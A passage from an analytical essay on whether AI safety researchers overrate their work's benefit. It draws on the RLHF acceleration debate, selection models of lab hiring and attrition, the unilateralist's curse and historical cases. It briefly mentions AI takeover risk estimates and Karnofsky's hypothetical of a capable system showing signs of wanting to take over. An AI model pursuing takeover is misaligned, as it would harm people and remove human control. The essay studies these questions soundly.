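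Christiano then rejected several arguments that RLHF had done net harm. He expected safety researchers to have contributed little to the field's speed, because they were a small part of it and weren't trying to speed it up. He argued that avoiding RLHF would have slowed AI for a while, but that progress would have been more abrupt later, when people realised what the models could do. He also argued that if RLHF hid a model's deeper problems, so would the cruder fixes that companies would have used instead. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work in those years put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not the top 10, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

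Christiano's main critic was Oliver Habryka, who made the $10 billion estimate and runs LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish. Habryka also complained about earlier forecasts. He had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI, and others had defended the research by denying this. He recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had thought a large commercial effect unlikely because companies would otherwise have been working on RLHF already.

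Habryka also doubted that someone else would have done the work soon. The only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF helped to commercialise AI. If Habryka is right, Christiano could have persuaded some of the people he counted as replacements to hold back.

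Habryka estimated the total speed-up from ChatGPT at 8 to 16 weeks, compared with Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks. He worried more about Microsoft and Google joining the race, because he thought they were less careful than the existing labs and expected them to make regulation harder.

Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and related methods to start working on models roughly a hundred times smaller than the ones these methods turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else, which he considered the most convincing argument against the work's impact. He also thought there was a better case that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train language models at all.

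Later that year, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked Christiano about the extra money that ChatGPT had drawn into AI. Christiano guessed that, on speed alone, the attention had been net negative. He thought this harm was much smaller than the harm from a general acceleration, partly because governments had begun to prepare. He still thought that alignment work as a whole would significantly reduce the risk of a takeover before it brought AI forward by a year. But he said that if AI does more harm than good even without a takeover, alignment work could easily be net negative, because it makes AI more useful and so more widespread.

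Even Habryka's 16 weeks is less than a third of a year. If Christiano's exchange rate is roughly right, their dispute about timing matters less than how much RLHF has reduced the risk of a takeover, which they argued about far less.

*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) identifies him as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he told Patel that better graders, and fixes for models that earn high scores without doing what people want, will help for the next few generations of models. He thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hoped that AI systems would find the solution themselves. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said that month that labs should stop their work on better algorithms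 "right now".

None of this amounts to withdrawing his verdict on his work from 2017 to 2020. But the main benefit he claimed in 2023, a first step towards methods that work on much stronger systems, depends on further steps that nobody has yet taken.

It is hard to say whether his years of work influenced that verdict. He had invested a lot, and he rejected nearly every argument for net harm. But he had held the background views behind his defence since 2015, before he joined OpenAI, and he volunteered a forecasting error and a harmful side effect. An honest reasoner could make these concessions and keep the same conclusion, but so could someone who would have kept it whatever the evidence. It would be easier to tell the two apart if he had said in 2017 how large a speed-up, or how long a delay in the follow-up work, would change his mind.

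### DeepMind on sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly lowered its opinion of its own work on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that split a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept a person can recognise. The team had designed improved versions of these networks, and in 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 of them.

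In March 2025, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues, compared ways of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. It tested detectors built from the autoencoders' features against a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. The autoencoder-based detectors did worse, especially on those.

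The team then gave lower priority to research on improving the autoencoders. It still thought they were useful for some purposes, such as exploring what a model has learned when researchers don't know what to look for. Google DeepMind released a larger collection, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025.

Sunk costs and self-justification both predict that the team would have found a reason to continue. Three things made the change easier. The test gave a clear number within months, an easy-to-run rival method showed what a good score looked like, and the researchers could keep their jobs and most of their skills while moving to other interpretability projects. A researcher who asks whether interpretability as a whole does harm has no such test and might have to resign if the answer is yes.

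The team's finding was about how useful the autoencoders were, not whether they did harm. But a less useful method has less benefit to offset any harm it does. If Ruth had judged sparse autoencoders barely net positive because she expected them to catch dangerous behaviour, the result should have made her reconsider whether they were net positive at all. A researcher can easily accept that a method works less well than hoped without revisiting the belief that it does more good than harm.

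### Stopping conditions set in advance

If people's beliefs drift towards whatever justifies their past, they can limit the effect by deciding beforehand what would make them stop. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several ways to reduce people's investment in a failing product. People invested less when they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course, and when they were judged on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

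William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin (1997) studied managers who had to decide whether to abandon a failing new product. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports that better information alone did little, but committing to a stopping rule in advance and giving the decision to someone new each helped.

Commitments can also change behaviour outside a simulated business. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a urine test for nicotine after six months. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and a surprise test at 12 months showed a similar gap. A researcher's promise to leave if the work proves harmful normally comes with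 neither an objective test nor a deposit to forfeit.

Frontier labs have tried something similar with responsible scaling policies, which Christiano helped promote. As he described them to Patel in 2023, a lab lists the threats it is worried about, the test results that would show a threat to be real, and the precautions it would then take. If it can't take them, it pauses. Anthropic adopted such a policy and later revised it, and people in AI safety criticized the revision. A lab may revise its policy because it has learned something, but if it can rewrite its own conditions, the policy gives it only limited protection against coming to believe that they no longer apply.

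Individuals can set conditions too. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from the public writing he wanted to do. He can check this fairly easily. He gave no comparable condition for when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and a reader asked him for one, quoting Holden Karnofsky's answer to a similar question from interviewer Rob Wiblin.

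Wiblin asked at what level of capability Anthropic would halt development and call on other labs to do the same. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that capability alone couldn't settle the question. He saw no good reason for a lab with an extremely capable system to pause if it had a strong enough case that the system wasn't trying to take over. If the system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he said he would refuse to take part and would turn to safety research.

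In situations between these cases, he thought the decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. Other companies might follow and governments might act, or everyone might laugh at the "doomers" and keep racing. He called this an inherently difficult political judgment and said he would ask his policy team and people who knew the other companies.

Karnofsky is right that a single test score would be a poor trigger. A threshold set too low would stop useful work needlessly, and people would learn to ignore it. But his approach leaves unclear cases to the lab's own judgment, when its staff will have the most invested and the facts will be least clear. He is willing to stop if a dangerous system shows signs of malice, and he could write that condition down now, with examples of such signs.

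For the grey area, a condition could hand the decision to someone else instead of requiring a halt. This would apply Boulding and colleagues' finding about new decision-makers, and nobody would have to predict the politics years ahead. Ruth could write today that if, by the end of 2027, her team's methods have caught nothing that a simpler method would have missed, she will show her reasoning to two people outside the field and let them decide whether she should move. She would have to choose the two people now, before she knows which answer she will want.

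## Who takes up the work

Pay, colleagues and past investment can change what people believe about work they already do. But a selection effect can mean that, from the start, people in a field overestimate the good their work does, as with the ten graduates who considered Ruth's job. The true effect of that job was close to zero. The selection effect also occurs when the work does good or harm, although the numbers differ.

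### Honest estimates and a filter

Suppose a kind of work has a true value *v*, which is positive if it does good and negative if it does harm. Everyone who considers joining makes an honest estimate, equal to *v* plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People join if their estimate is above zero.

The share who join is Φ(*v*), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *v*. The average estimate among those who join is

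*v* + φ(*v*)/Φ(*v*),

where φ(*v*) is the height of the normal curve at *v*. This is the mean of a truncated normal distribution, a normal curve with one side cut off. The added term is always positive, so the people who join overrate the work on average, whatever its true value.

| True value | Share who join | Average estimate of those who join | Average estimate of those who decline |
|---|---|---|---|
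| −1 | 16% | +0.53 | −1.29 |
| −0.5 | 31% | +0.64 | −1.01 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| +0.5 | 69% | +1.01 | −0.64 |
| +1 | 84% | +1.29 | −0.53 |

If 100 people consider joining a project, about 31 join if its true value is −0.5 and about 69 join if it is +0.5. Everyone who joins thinks the work is positive in both cases, so a visitor learns nothing by asking them whether it does good or harm. Their enthusiasm is a slightly better guide, but it rises by only 0.37 when the true value rises by 1, and the visitor could use it only if everyone measured value on the same scale. Most of the information is in how many informed people declined. Each person is about 2.2 times as likely to decline if the work is worth −0.5 as if it is worth +0.5.

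Pay complicates this. Suppose a generous salary persuades people to join unless their estimate is below −1. Work worth −0.5 will then attract 69% of the people who consider it, the same share that work worth +0.5 attracted before. But about 55% of those who join will privately think the work does harm. If a confidential survey of well-paid staff found almost no one who thought this, then either few had joined against their own estimate or those who had since changed their minds.

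### The best-looking option

Most people choose a career by comparing several. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, argues that people who pick the action they think most likely to succeed will more often pick one whose chances they overrated than one whose chances they underrated, because the options they underrate tend to lose the comparison.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, make a similar argument about estimates of value. Their simplest example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in each estimate. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54. It shrinks as the true values move further apart, and this still held after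 Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation.

Suppose Ruth compared interpretability, AI policy and pandemic prevention, and none of them would have done any good or harm. The field she chose would still have looked clearly beneficial to her. Someone who chose pandemic prevention instead would think the same of that field, and each would think the other had overrated their own.

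Smith and Winkler propose a remedy they call disciplined skepticism. Before looking at an estimate, the analyst writes down how valuable such options usually are. The analyst then moves the estimate towards that figure, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is. If Ruth thinks projects like hers average zero and vary about as much as her own errors do, she should halve her estimate, so +0.64 becomes +0.32. This removes the expected disappointment over many decisions but doesn't change the sign. If she instead thinks such projects average −0.5, her raw estimate must be above +0.5 for the corrected one to be positive. The corrected sign therefore depends on her prior view of AI projects in general, and people disagree just as much about that.

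Van den Steen's model also explains why reasonable people may see no need for a correction. The people in it process information rationally but start from different prior beliefs, and each considers their own prior correct. They look too optimistic only to someone with a different prior. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), an earlier version, adds that two people's estimates of their own contributions to a joint result will often total more than 100%. If two safety teams each claim 70% of the credit for catching a dangerous flaw, at least one is overcounting its benefit when it judges whether its work does good.

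### When one person is enough

In the entry model, harmful work does more damage the more people join. Some actions need only one person, such as publishing a training technique that speeds up AI development. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study actions of this kind, which any member of a group can take alone. If *N* people judge the action independently and each goes ahead when their estimate is positive, the chance that somebody does so is

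1 − [1 − Φ(*v*)]<sup>*N*</sup>.

If an action is worth −0.5, a single judge goes ahead with it 31% of the time. With five judges, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 84%, and with 20 it is over 99.9%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The average of the five estimates would be positive only 13% of the time, but the action goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is positive.

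"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" uses the hydrogen bomb as one example. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all of them had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought the secrecy did more harm than disclosure would, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should ask what the action would be worth if their estimate were the most favourable in the group. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and values average zero, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. To apply this, a researcher has to know how many others have had the same idea, which is hard to find out because those who thought it dangerous will have kept quiet.

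The rule also works only if others follow it. If 20 people could publish a harmful technique, and 19 of them will do so whenever they think it beneficial, the last person's restraint changes almost nothing. The result changes if a whole community adopts the rule, as Ellen argued about lab jobs.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support more conformity. Many valuable reforms and discoveries began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved. The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a lab let any one of five independent evaluators block a release, a release worth +0.5 would have an 84% chance of being blocked.

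### Confidence and conscience

Candidates judge themselves as well as the work. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested how such self-judgments affect people's decisions to enter a market. The few highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The experimenters ranked people at random in some rounds and by their score on puzzles or a quiz in others.

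More people entered when skill decided the ranking. The difference was largest in sessions whose participants had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their earnings. Entrants in those sessions tended to lose money as a group. Many participants foresaw that the average entrant would lose but expected to do better themselves. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had also volunteered because they believed they were skilled.

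A candidate for a lab job can make the same mistake. Someone who thinks, "I would be more careful than whoever gets this job if I turn it down," may forget that the other applicants think so too. This belief lowers the candidate's opinion of the replacement and so makes joining look more beneficial. But the error can go the other way. Don Moore and Daylian Cain (2007) found in *Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that people enter contests too readily when the task is easy and too rarely when it is hard, because they forget that their rivals will struggle as well. Alignment is hard, so some capable people may underrate themselves and stay out.

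People also differ in how much it bothers them to take part in something that may be wrong. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) models a worker who accepts a job if the wage, minus the cost of effort and a moral cost, is at least as good as the alternative. The moral cost is the job's perceived immorality multiplied by the worker's own aversion to immoral acts. Jobs that seem more immoral therefore have to pay more, and the people who take them are those who mind the immorality least.

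Schneider and colleagues found that Swiss industries that people rated as immoral paid more, even after they adjusted for many differences between workers and jobs. They also ran a laboratory labour market in which the "immoral" job required workers to make a false statement and reduced donations to good causes. Participants who had earlier shown less aversion to immoral acts were more likely to get this job, but no more likely to get it when it was harmless.

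Their second experiment is closer to the choice a safety researcher faces. The number of jobs was fixed, so refusing one could not reduce the total amount of harmful work, but a worker who accepted could give up some money to reduce the harm. Anyone who cared only about consequences should therefore have wanted the job, yet the more moral participants still tended to avoid it. Some people who refuse work at a frontier lab may likewise think they could do good there but not want to be involved. An observer who assumed that everyone who refuses expects to do harm would overestimate how harmful informed people think the work is.

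Schneider and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that workers in the immoral job gave up money to reduce harm more often than workers in a matching "moral" job gave it up to increase the benefit, although the immoral job had attracted people who seemed to care less. They have only tentative explanations, such as the higher wage making people more generous. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to predict how staff will behave from the kind of person a job attracts.

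It is unclear which way this kind of sorting works at frontier labs. Some people see the labs as reckless, while others join because they feel a moral duty to make AI safe, so a strong conscience could lead someone either to avoid the labs or to join one.

### Hiring people who agree

In *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), Van den Steen argues that employers also prefer staff who share their beliefs. Managers cannot make every decision themselves, and an employee with the same beliefs will make the choices they would have made. Candidates look for like-minded firms for the same reason. Once people work together, learning from the same experiences brings their beliefs closer still. Van den Steen expects the effect to be stronger where employees make more important decisions, as research staff at a frontier lab do.

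Suppose a lab whose work is worth −0.5 hires only people whose estimate is above +0.5. It hires 16% of those who consider the job instead of 31%, and its staff's average estimate rises from +0.64 to +1.03. That is almost the same as the average at a lab whose work is worth +0.5 and that hires everyone who wants to join. Even a visitor who could measure enthusiasm perfectly could not tell the two labs apart without knowing how each one hires.

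A lab has ordinary reasons to hire people who believe in its work, since people who think a project is harmful may do it badly or quit. But when its staff agree that the work does good, they agree partly because the lab selected for that belief in interviews.

### Who becomes an expert

Selection can also affect opinion among people who only study a question. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a 2021 forum post, gives philosophers of religion as an example. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all respondents. People who find God's existence plausible have more reason to spend a career studying it.

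The post argues that this would happen even if everyone were perfectly rational and shared the same values and prior beliefs. It requires only that people come across different evidence, choose subjects they expect to be worth studying, and find a subject more worth studying if they already accept its premises. AI safety plausibly meets all three conditions.

One commenter on the post objected that fully rational people would learn from each other's opinions until they agreed. The reply was that agreement would require them to share every belief faster than new evidence reached them. Another commenter objected to the post's example of string theory, because physicists tend to agree once good evidence arrives, regardless of who chose to enter the field. Selection therefore matters most where no experiment can correct the hopes that drew people into a subject, as with the net effect of safety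 research.

Experts often dismiss critics by asking whether they have engaged with the arguments. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the core of an essay of the same name by the economist Philip Trammell, which explains why this question can mislead. People hear one round of arguments for an unusual claim and continue only if they find those arguments compelling. How compelling the arguments seem depends partly on their true strength and partly on chance. So the people who reach the later rounds are those the earlier rounds happened to persuade.

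Suppose the case that interpretability does more good than harm has five steps, and each person has an 80% chance of accepting each step and stops listening after rejecting one. Of 1,000 people who start, about 410 accept the first four steps and hear the fifth, and about 328 accept that too. So 80% of the people who have heard the whole case believe it. If all 1,000 had heard every step, 33% would have accepted all five.

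Believers would also find each critic easy to dismiss. Each critic rejects a step that 80% of people accept, so believers can truthfully say about every critic that most people disagree with the objection, even though two-thirds of people object to at least one step. This doesn't show that the claim is false, because the numbers would be the same for a true claim whose steps were equally hard to accept.

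Raemon, a commenter on the post, replied that the quality of the engagement matters too. He had been slow to accept that AI was dangerous because he thought clever people might be able to argue him into believing it. Reading the critics helped change his mind over four years, because many did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad rebuttals are some evidence for a claim, but thought selection effects were so strong and hard to remove that this evidence could only be weak.

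Weak rebuttals may also come from a lack of motive. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone has good reason to spend years on the subject, raise money and prepare answers to every objection. Someone who reads two articles and is unconvinced usually goes back to whatever they think matters more. The few sceptics who write at length often do so because they dislike the people involved or enjoy mocking them, which makes their essays worse. A newcomer will find the believers' case polished and the sceptics' case careless, whichever side is right. The more motivated side can easily be right, as it was about the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

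This explanation fits people who doubt that AI is dangerous better than it fits people who think safety work does harm. Ellen accepts the danger and believes that safety researchers at the labs are adding to it, so he has as strong a reason to write as those researchers do. The missing critics are more likely to be people who looked at alignment research, judged it useless or slightly harmful, and took a job elsewhere. They had no emergency to warn anyone about, so their opinion rarely appears in the published debate.

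### Weighing the arguments anyway

People can use selection effects as an excuse to ignore arguments altogether. Rob Bensinger, a long-time staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, made this complaint in reply to an essay sceptical of AI risk. He said that selection affects every widespread claim to some degree. For example, he said, people presumably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones because the longer ones are more cumbersome, but nobody concludes that they cannot judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true.

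In his view, selection usually means that a reader has to spend a little longer finding the best arguments on the neglected side, not that the reader must stay uncertain however strong the arguments look. He also thought an imbalance of effort matters less in an old debate, because most of the important arguments are already public. Even if people put ten times as much work into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, the imbalance matters far less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth.

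Bensinger is right that a reader who weighs the arguments gains something that counting heads cannot provide, which in the entry model is one new estimate that no employer has filtered. But he was defending the claim that AI is dangerous, which people have debated in public for decades. Whether a particular team's work does net good depends more on facts that no essay contains, such as how much its results helped a rival. A reader who has found every published argument can still have a very noisy estimate, and the people with the best access to the missing facts are the ones who joined.

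### Asking the people who declined

Labs know who accepted their job offers and who declined. An independent researcher could contact both groups in confidence and ask each person whether they had expected the work to do good or harm, and why they took or turned down the job.

People who declined the work would have biases of their own. Someone who turned down shares in Anthropic a few years ago may have given up millions of dollars, and believing that the company does harm makes that easier to live with. People who decline also stop learning about the work. In *Rational learning and information sampling* (2011), Gaël Le Mens and Jerker Denrell show that this can bias even people who reason perfectly and know how they came by their information. Someone who overrates an option tries it and discovers the mistake, while someone who underrates it stays away and doesn't. Where a job gives clear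 feedback, outsiders would therefore be too pessimistic and insiders closer to the truth. Lab staff would have this advantage in judging whether a method works, but hardly any in judging whether it does good.

The most useful people to ask whether the work does good or harm may be those who turned down a job doing it for an unrelated reason, such as a visa problem or a parent's illness. Their opinion of the work did not decide whether they joined, so they have no need to defend their choice. They are still a skewed sample, though, because they all applied, and most people who thought the work harmful would not have.

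A researcher could avoid that filter by surveying everyone at an earlier stage, such as the start of a training programme in AI safety or a doctorate in machine learning, and then recording where they go. A doctorate would be better, because a safety programme has already attracted people who believe in safety work. In the entry model, the average answer of 25 randomly chosen people would typically miss the true value by only 0.2, which is usually accurate enough to tell work worth −0.5 from work worth +0.5.

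Real candidates' mistakes are less independent, since many have read the same essays and listened to the same teachers. If the correlation between any two people's errors were 0.2, the average would typically miss by about 0.45 times one person's typical error, even with a very large number of answers. A large survey of candidates would remove the effect of who joined, but not a mistake most of them shared before they applied.

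## Who leaves, and what that does to the views that remain

A survey of candidates would miss what happens after they join. Some people take a job despite their doubts, and others develop doubts after they start. If doubters leave faster than everyone else, the staff's average opinion of the lab's work will rise even if nobody changes their mind.

### Departures with no change of mind

Suppose a lab starts with 60 supporters, who think its work does more good than harm, and 40 doubters, who think it does more harm than good. Each year 5% of the supporters and 25% of the doubters leave, and the lab hires nobody.

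| | Supporters | Doubters | Supporters' share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 year | 57 | 30 | 66% |
| After 2 years | 54.2 | 22.5 | 71% |
| After 3 years | 51.4 | 16.9 | 75% |

The ratio of supporters to doubters has grown each year by a factor of 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, purely because supporters are more likely to stay, and at that rate it doubles roughly every three years. Someone who visited at the start and again three years later might wrongly think that experience of the work had won people over. If 12% of supporters and 15% of doubters left each year instead, the supporters' share would reach only 62%. A lab can therefore lose many people without much effect on the balance of opinion if supporters and doubters leave at similar rates.

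Asking only the people who left would not show the original balance of views either. About 32 have left, and 23 of them think the work does harm, which is 73% of the leavers, compared with 40% of the original staff.

Real labs also hire. Suppose this one refills its 100 places at the end of each year. The result depends on the recruits:

| Supporters among recruits | Supporters among staff after 3 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
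|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| 90% | 81% | 95% | 98% |

Hiring slows the change if recruits are as divided as the original staff, because it brings in new doubters, but speeds it up if recruits are mostly supporters. In the long run, the ratio of supporters to doubters on the staff is five times the ratio among recruits, because doubters leave five times as fast.

Departures matter less at a lab that grows quickly. If the lab doubles in size every year and 90% of its recruits are supporters, the supporters' share reaches about 90% after three years. It would reach about 88% even if supporters and doubters both left at 13% a year. Anthropic has grown from a handful of founders to about 5,300 employees in roughly five years, so if its staff think alike, the main reason is more likely to be who joined than who left.

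### Exit and voice

Departures can also make it harder for an organisation to correct its mistakes. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most forcefully. Hirschman had seen this with the Nigerian railways, which stayed inefficient even though they were losing business to trucks. The customers most likely to press for improvements had switched, and public money covered the lost revenue.

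Suppose a supporter at the lab in the example discusses the lab's work with four randomly chosen colleagues. The chance that at least one of them is a doubter is 87% at the start and 68% after three years without hiring. If the lab keeps filling vacancies with new hires, 90% of whom are supporters, the chance eventually falls to about 8%. A supporter could then go for months without hearing an objection from anyone who holds it.

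Hirschman thought loyalty could slow this process. People attached to an organisation put off leaving and have more reason to speak up while they stay. He also considered harms that nobody can escape by leaving. An official who resigns over a disastrous war still lives in the country fighting it, so staying to limit the damage can make sense, and the reason for staying seems stronger as things get worse. Hirschman distrusted this reasoning because it is so convenient for people who want to keep their jobs. He noted that the American government tolerated a few known doubters among its senior officials during the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and found them easy to discount.

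Lab staff can speak out without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. If staff can protest and keep their jobs, fewer will need to resign to be heard.

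### Whether misfits leave

The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave a more general account in 1987, which he called attraction-selection-attrition. Organisations attract people who expect to suit them, hire those who seem to fit, and lose those who turn out not to, so their members should become more alike over time. According to *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008), Schneider held that people's attributes "are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior".

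Benjamin Schneider, Brent Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations* (1998), tested the prediction on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations. As predicted, managers' personalities differed systematically between organisations. But this comparison can't show that misfits left, because they may never have applied, or managers in the same organisation may have grown alike by working together.

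Studies of departures have had mixed results. *Some Differences Make a Difference* (Jackson, Brett and colleagues, 1991) followed the top management teams of 93 bank holding companies for four years. Teams with more varied members had higher turnover, and managers who differed more from their teammates were more likely to leave. But they differed in things like age, education and career history, not opinions about banking. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports no relationship between personality similarity and attrition.

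Jennifer Chatman's *Matching People and Organizations* (1991) is more relevant to AI labs because it measured values. Chatman studied new auditors at eight large American accounting firms and found that those whose values matched their firm's tended to stay longer. Believing that one's work harms the world seems a stronger reason to leave than, for example, disagreeing with a firm about the importance of teamwork. But people who believe this may stay to change things, so the effect on departures could be larger or smaller than the one Chatman found.

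### Evaporative cooling and the failed prophecy

Some cults seem to become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that the sceptical members leave first, so the average member who remains is more committed. He compared this to the way physicists can cool a trapped gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of those that remain. The usual explanation had been that members who had given up everything for a belief could not bear to drop it.

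This first step is the same as in the attrition model. He then added a second step, in which people do change their minds. Once the moderates have gone, the remaining members hear mainly from one another and may grow more extreme. He therefore advised groups to be slow to expel dissenters. If a group expels its most extreme critic, someone with milder objections becomes the strongest remaining dissenter and may be the next to go.

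Yudkowsky's examples were anecdotes. Followers of the philosopher Ayn Rand split after they learned of her affair with a colleague, and those who stayed reportedly became more fanatical. On a mailing list he used, a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of the libertarians left or stopped posting, and the list moved left. He also cited *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who infiltrated a small group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, had predicted that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. One member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to arrive. The psychologists reported that committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before.

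Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with newly unsealed research notes and concluded that its central claims were false. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date of the flood. Martin's followers had sent out press releases, published letters in a UFO magazine and announced a book of her teachings. The group dissolved soon after the prophecy failed. Martin told another magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a flying saucer to pick her up. She gathered new followers, but none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prediction.

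The psychologists had also influenced what they were observing. One of the paid observers made up psychic messages, and members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to come, Riecken pressed the group to admit that the prophecy was wrong, then walked out of the house. He returned and announced that his doubts were gone. It was only after this that Martin wrote the message saying that the group's goodness had saved the world from the flood.

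Kelly's evidence is strongest on the group's recruiting and break-up, and weaker on what each member believed afterwards. He accepts that members stood by the prophecy for several days. Martin and her two main followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, went on believing in contact with aliens, and Kelly found no formal recantation by either of the Laugheads. He infers that they gave up the prophecy partly from its absence from their later writings, but people can also keep quiet about a belief they still hold because it embarrasses them.

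Still, *When Prophecy Fails* no longer supports the idea that groups grow stronger after such a shock. A doubter did leave Martin's group early, but the rest soon dispersed too. Kelly cites several studies of other groups in which a failed prediction reduced membership, conviction or recruiting. One found that failed prophecies hurt recruitment among the Jehovah's Witnesses, whom Yudkowsky had used as an example of survival. Kelly also thinks scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because surviving groups are easier to study than vanished ones.

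When doubters leave a group at a higher rate than believers, believers make up a larger share of those who remain, but this matters only if the group survives. Suppose a group of 60 believers and 40 doubters suffers a shock that drives away 60% of the believers and 90% of the doubters. Believers then make up 86% of the group, but only 28 people are left, and they may soon give up. A frontier lab that loses its doubters can hire replacements and carry on.

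### Rotblat at Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British scientists working on the atomic bomb. He explained why he left in an article 40 years later, part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces as *Rotblat Account*. He had wanted the Allies to have a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the danger of an arms race. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave.

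So he had concluded that the work no longer served its purpose. Forty years later, he wrote of "the mistakes we made then", but he could not promise that he would act differently in a similar situation.

Rotblat also asked why his colleagues had stayed when many of them had joined for the same reason he had. The most common answer was scientific curiosity: they wanted to see whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared that leaving would damage their careers. He considered all of them part of a minority with a social conscience, and thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

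An observer who took staying as approval would have counted the people worried about their careers as supporters. Rotblat's departure also barely changed the balance of opinion, because he was one of hundreds of scientists. He told his story to a writer in The New York Review of Books, who knew of nobody else who left for that reason.

His departure might still have changed some minds if his colleagues had known why he left. But security officials forbade him to discuss it and, according to the same writer, threatened him with arrest if he did. He agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. In Hirschman's terms, the officials allowed exit but prevented him from combining it with voice.

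Martin Underwood found papers in Rotblat's archive that contradict parts of his account (*Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, 2013). Rotblat's biographer, Brown, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the article suggests, though no less noble (*The physicist who fought war and cancer*, 2025). Rotblat went back to nuclear physics in Liverpool, where his former chief wanted him to collate data that British scientists had brought home from the bomb project. Brown dates his decisions to campaign against nuclear weapons and move into medical physics to the months after Hiroshima, and he didn't take up a medical post until 1950. People who leave also have a past to justify, and over 40 years Rotblat may have come to remember a confused decision as a clear one.

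### From OpenAI to Anthropic

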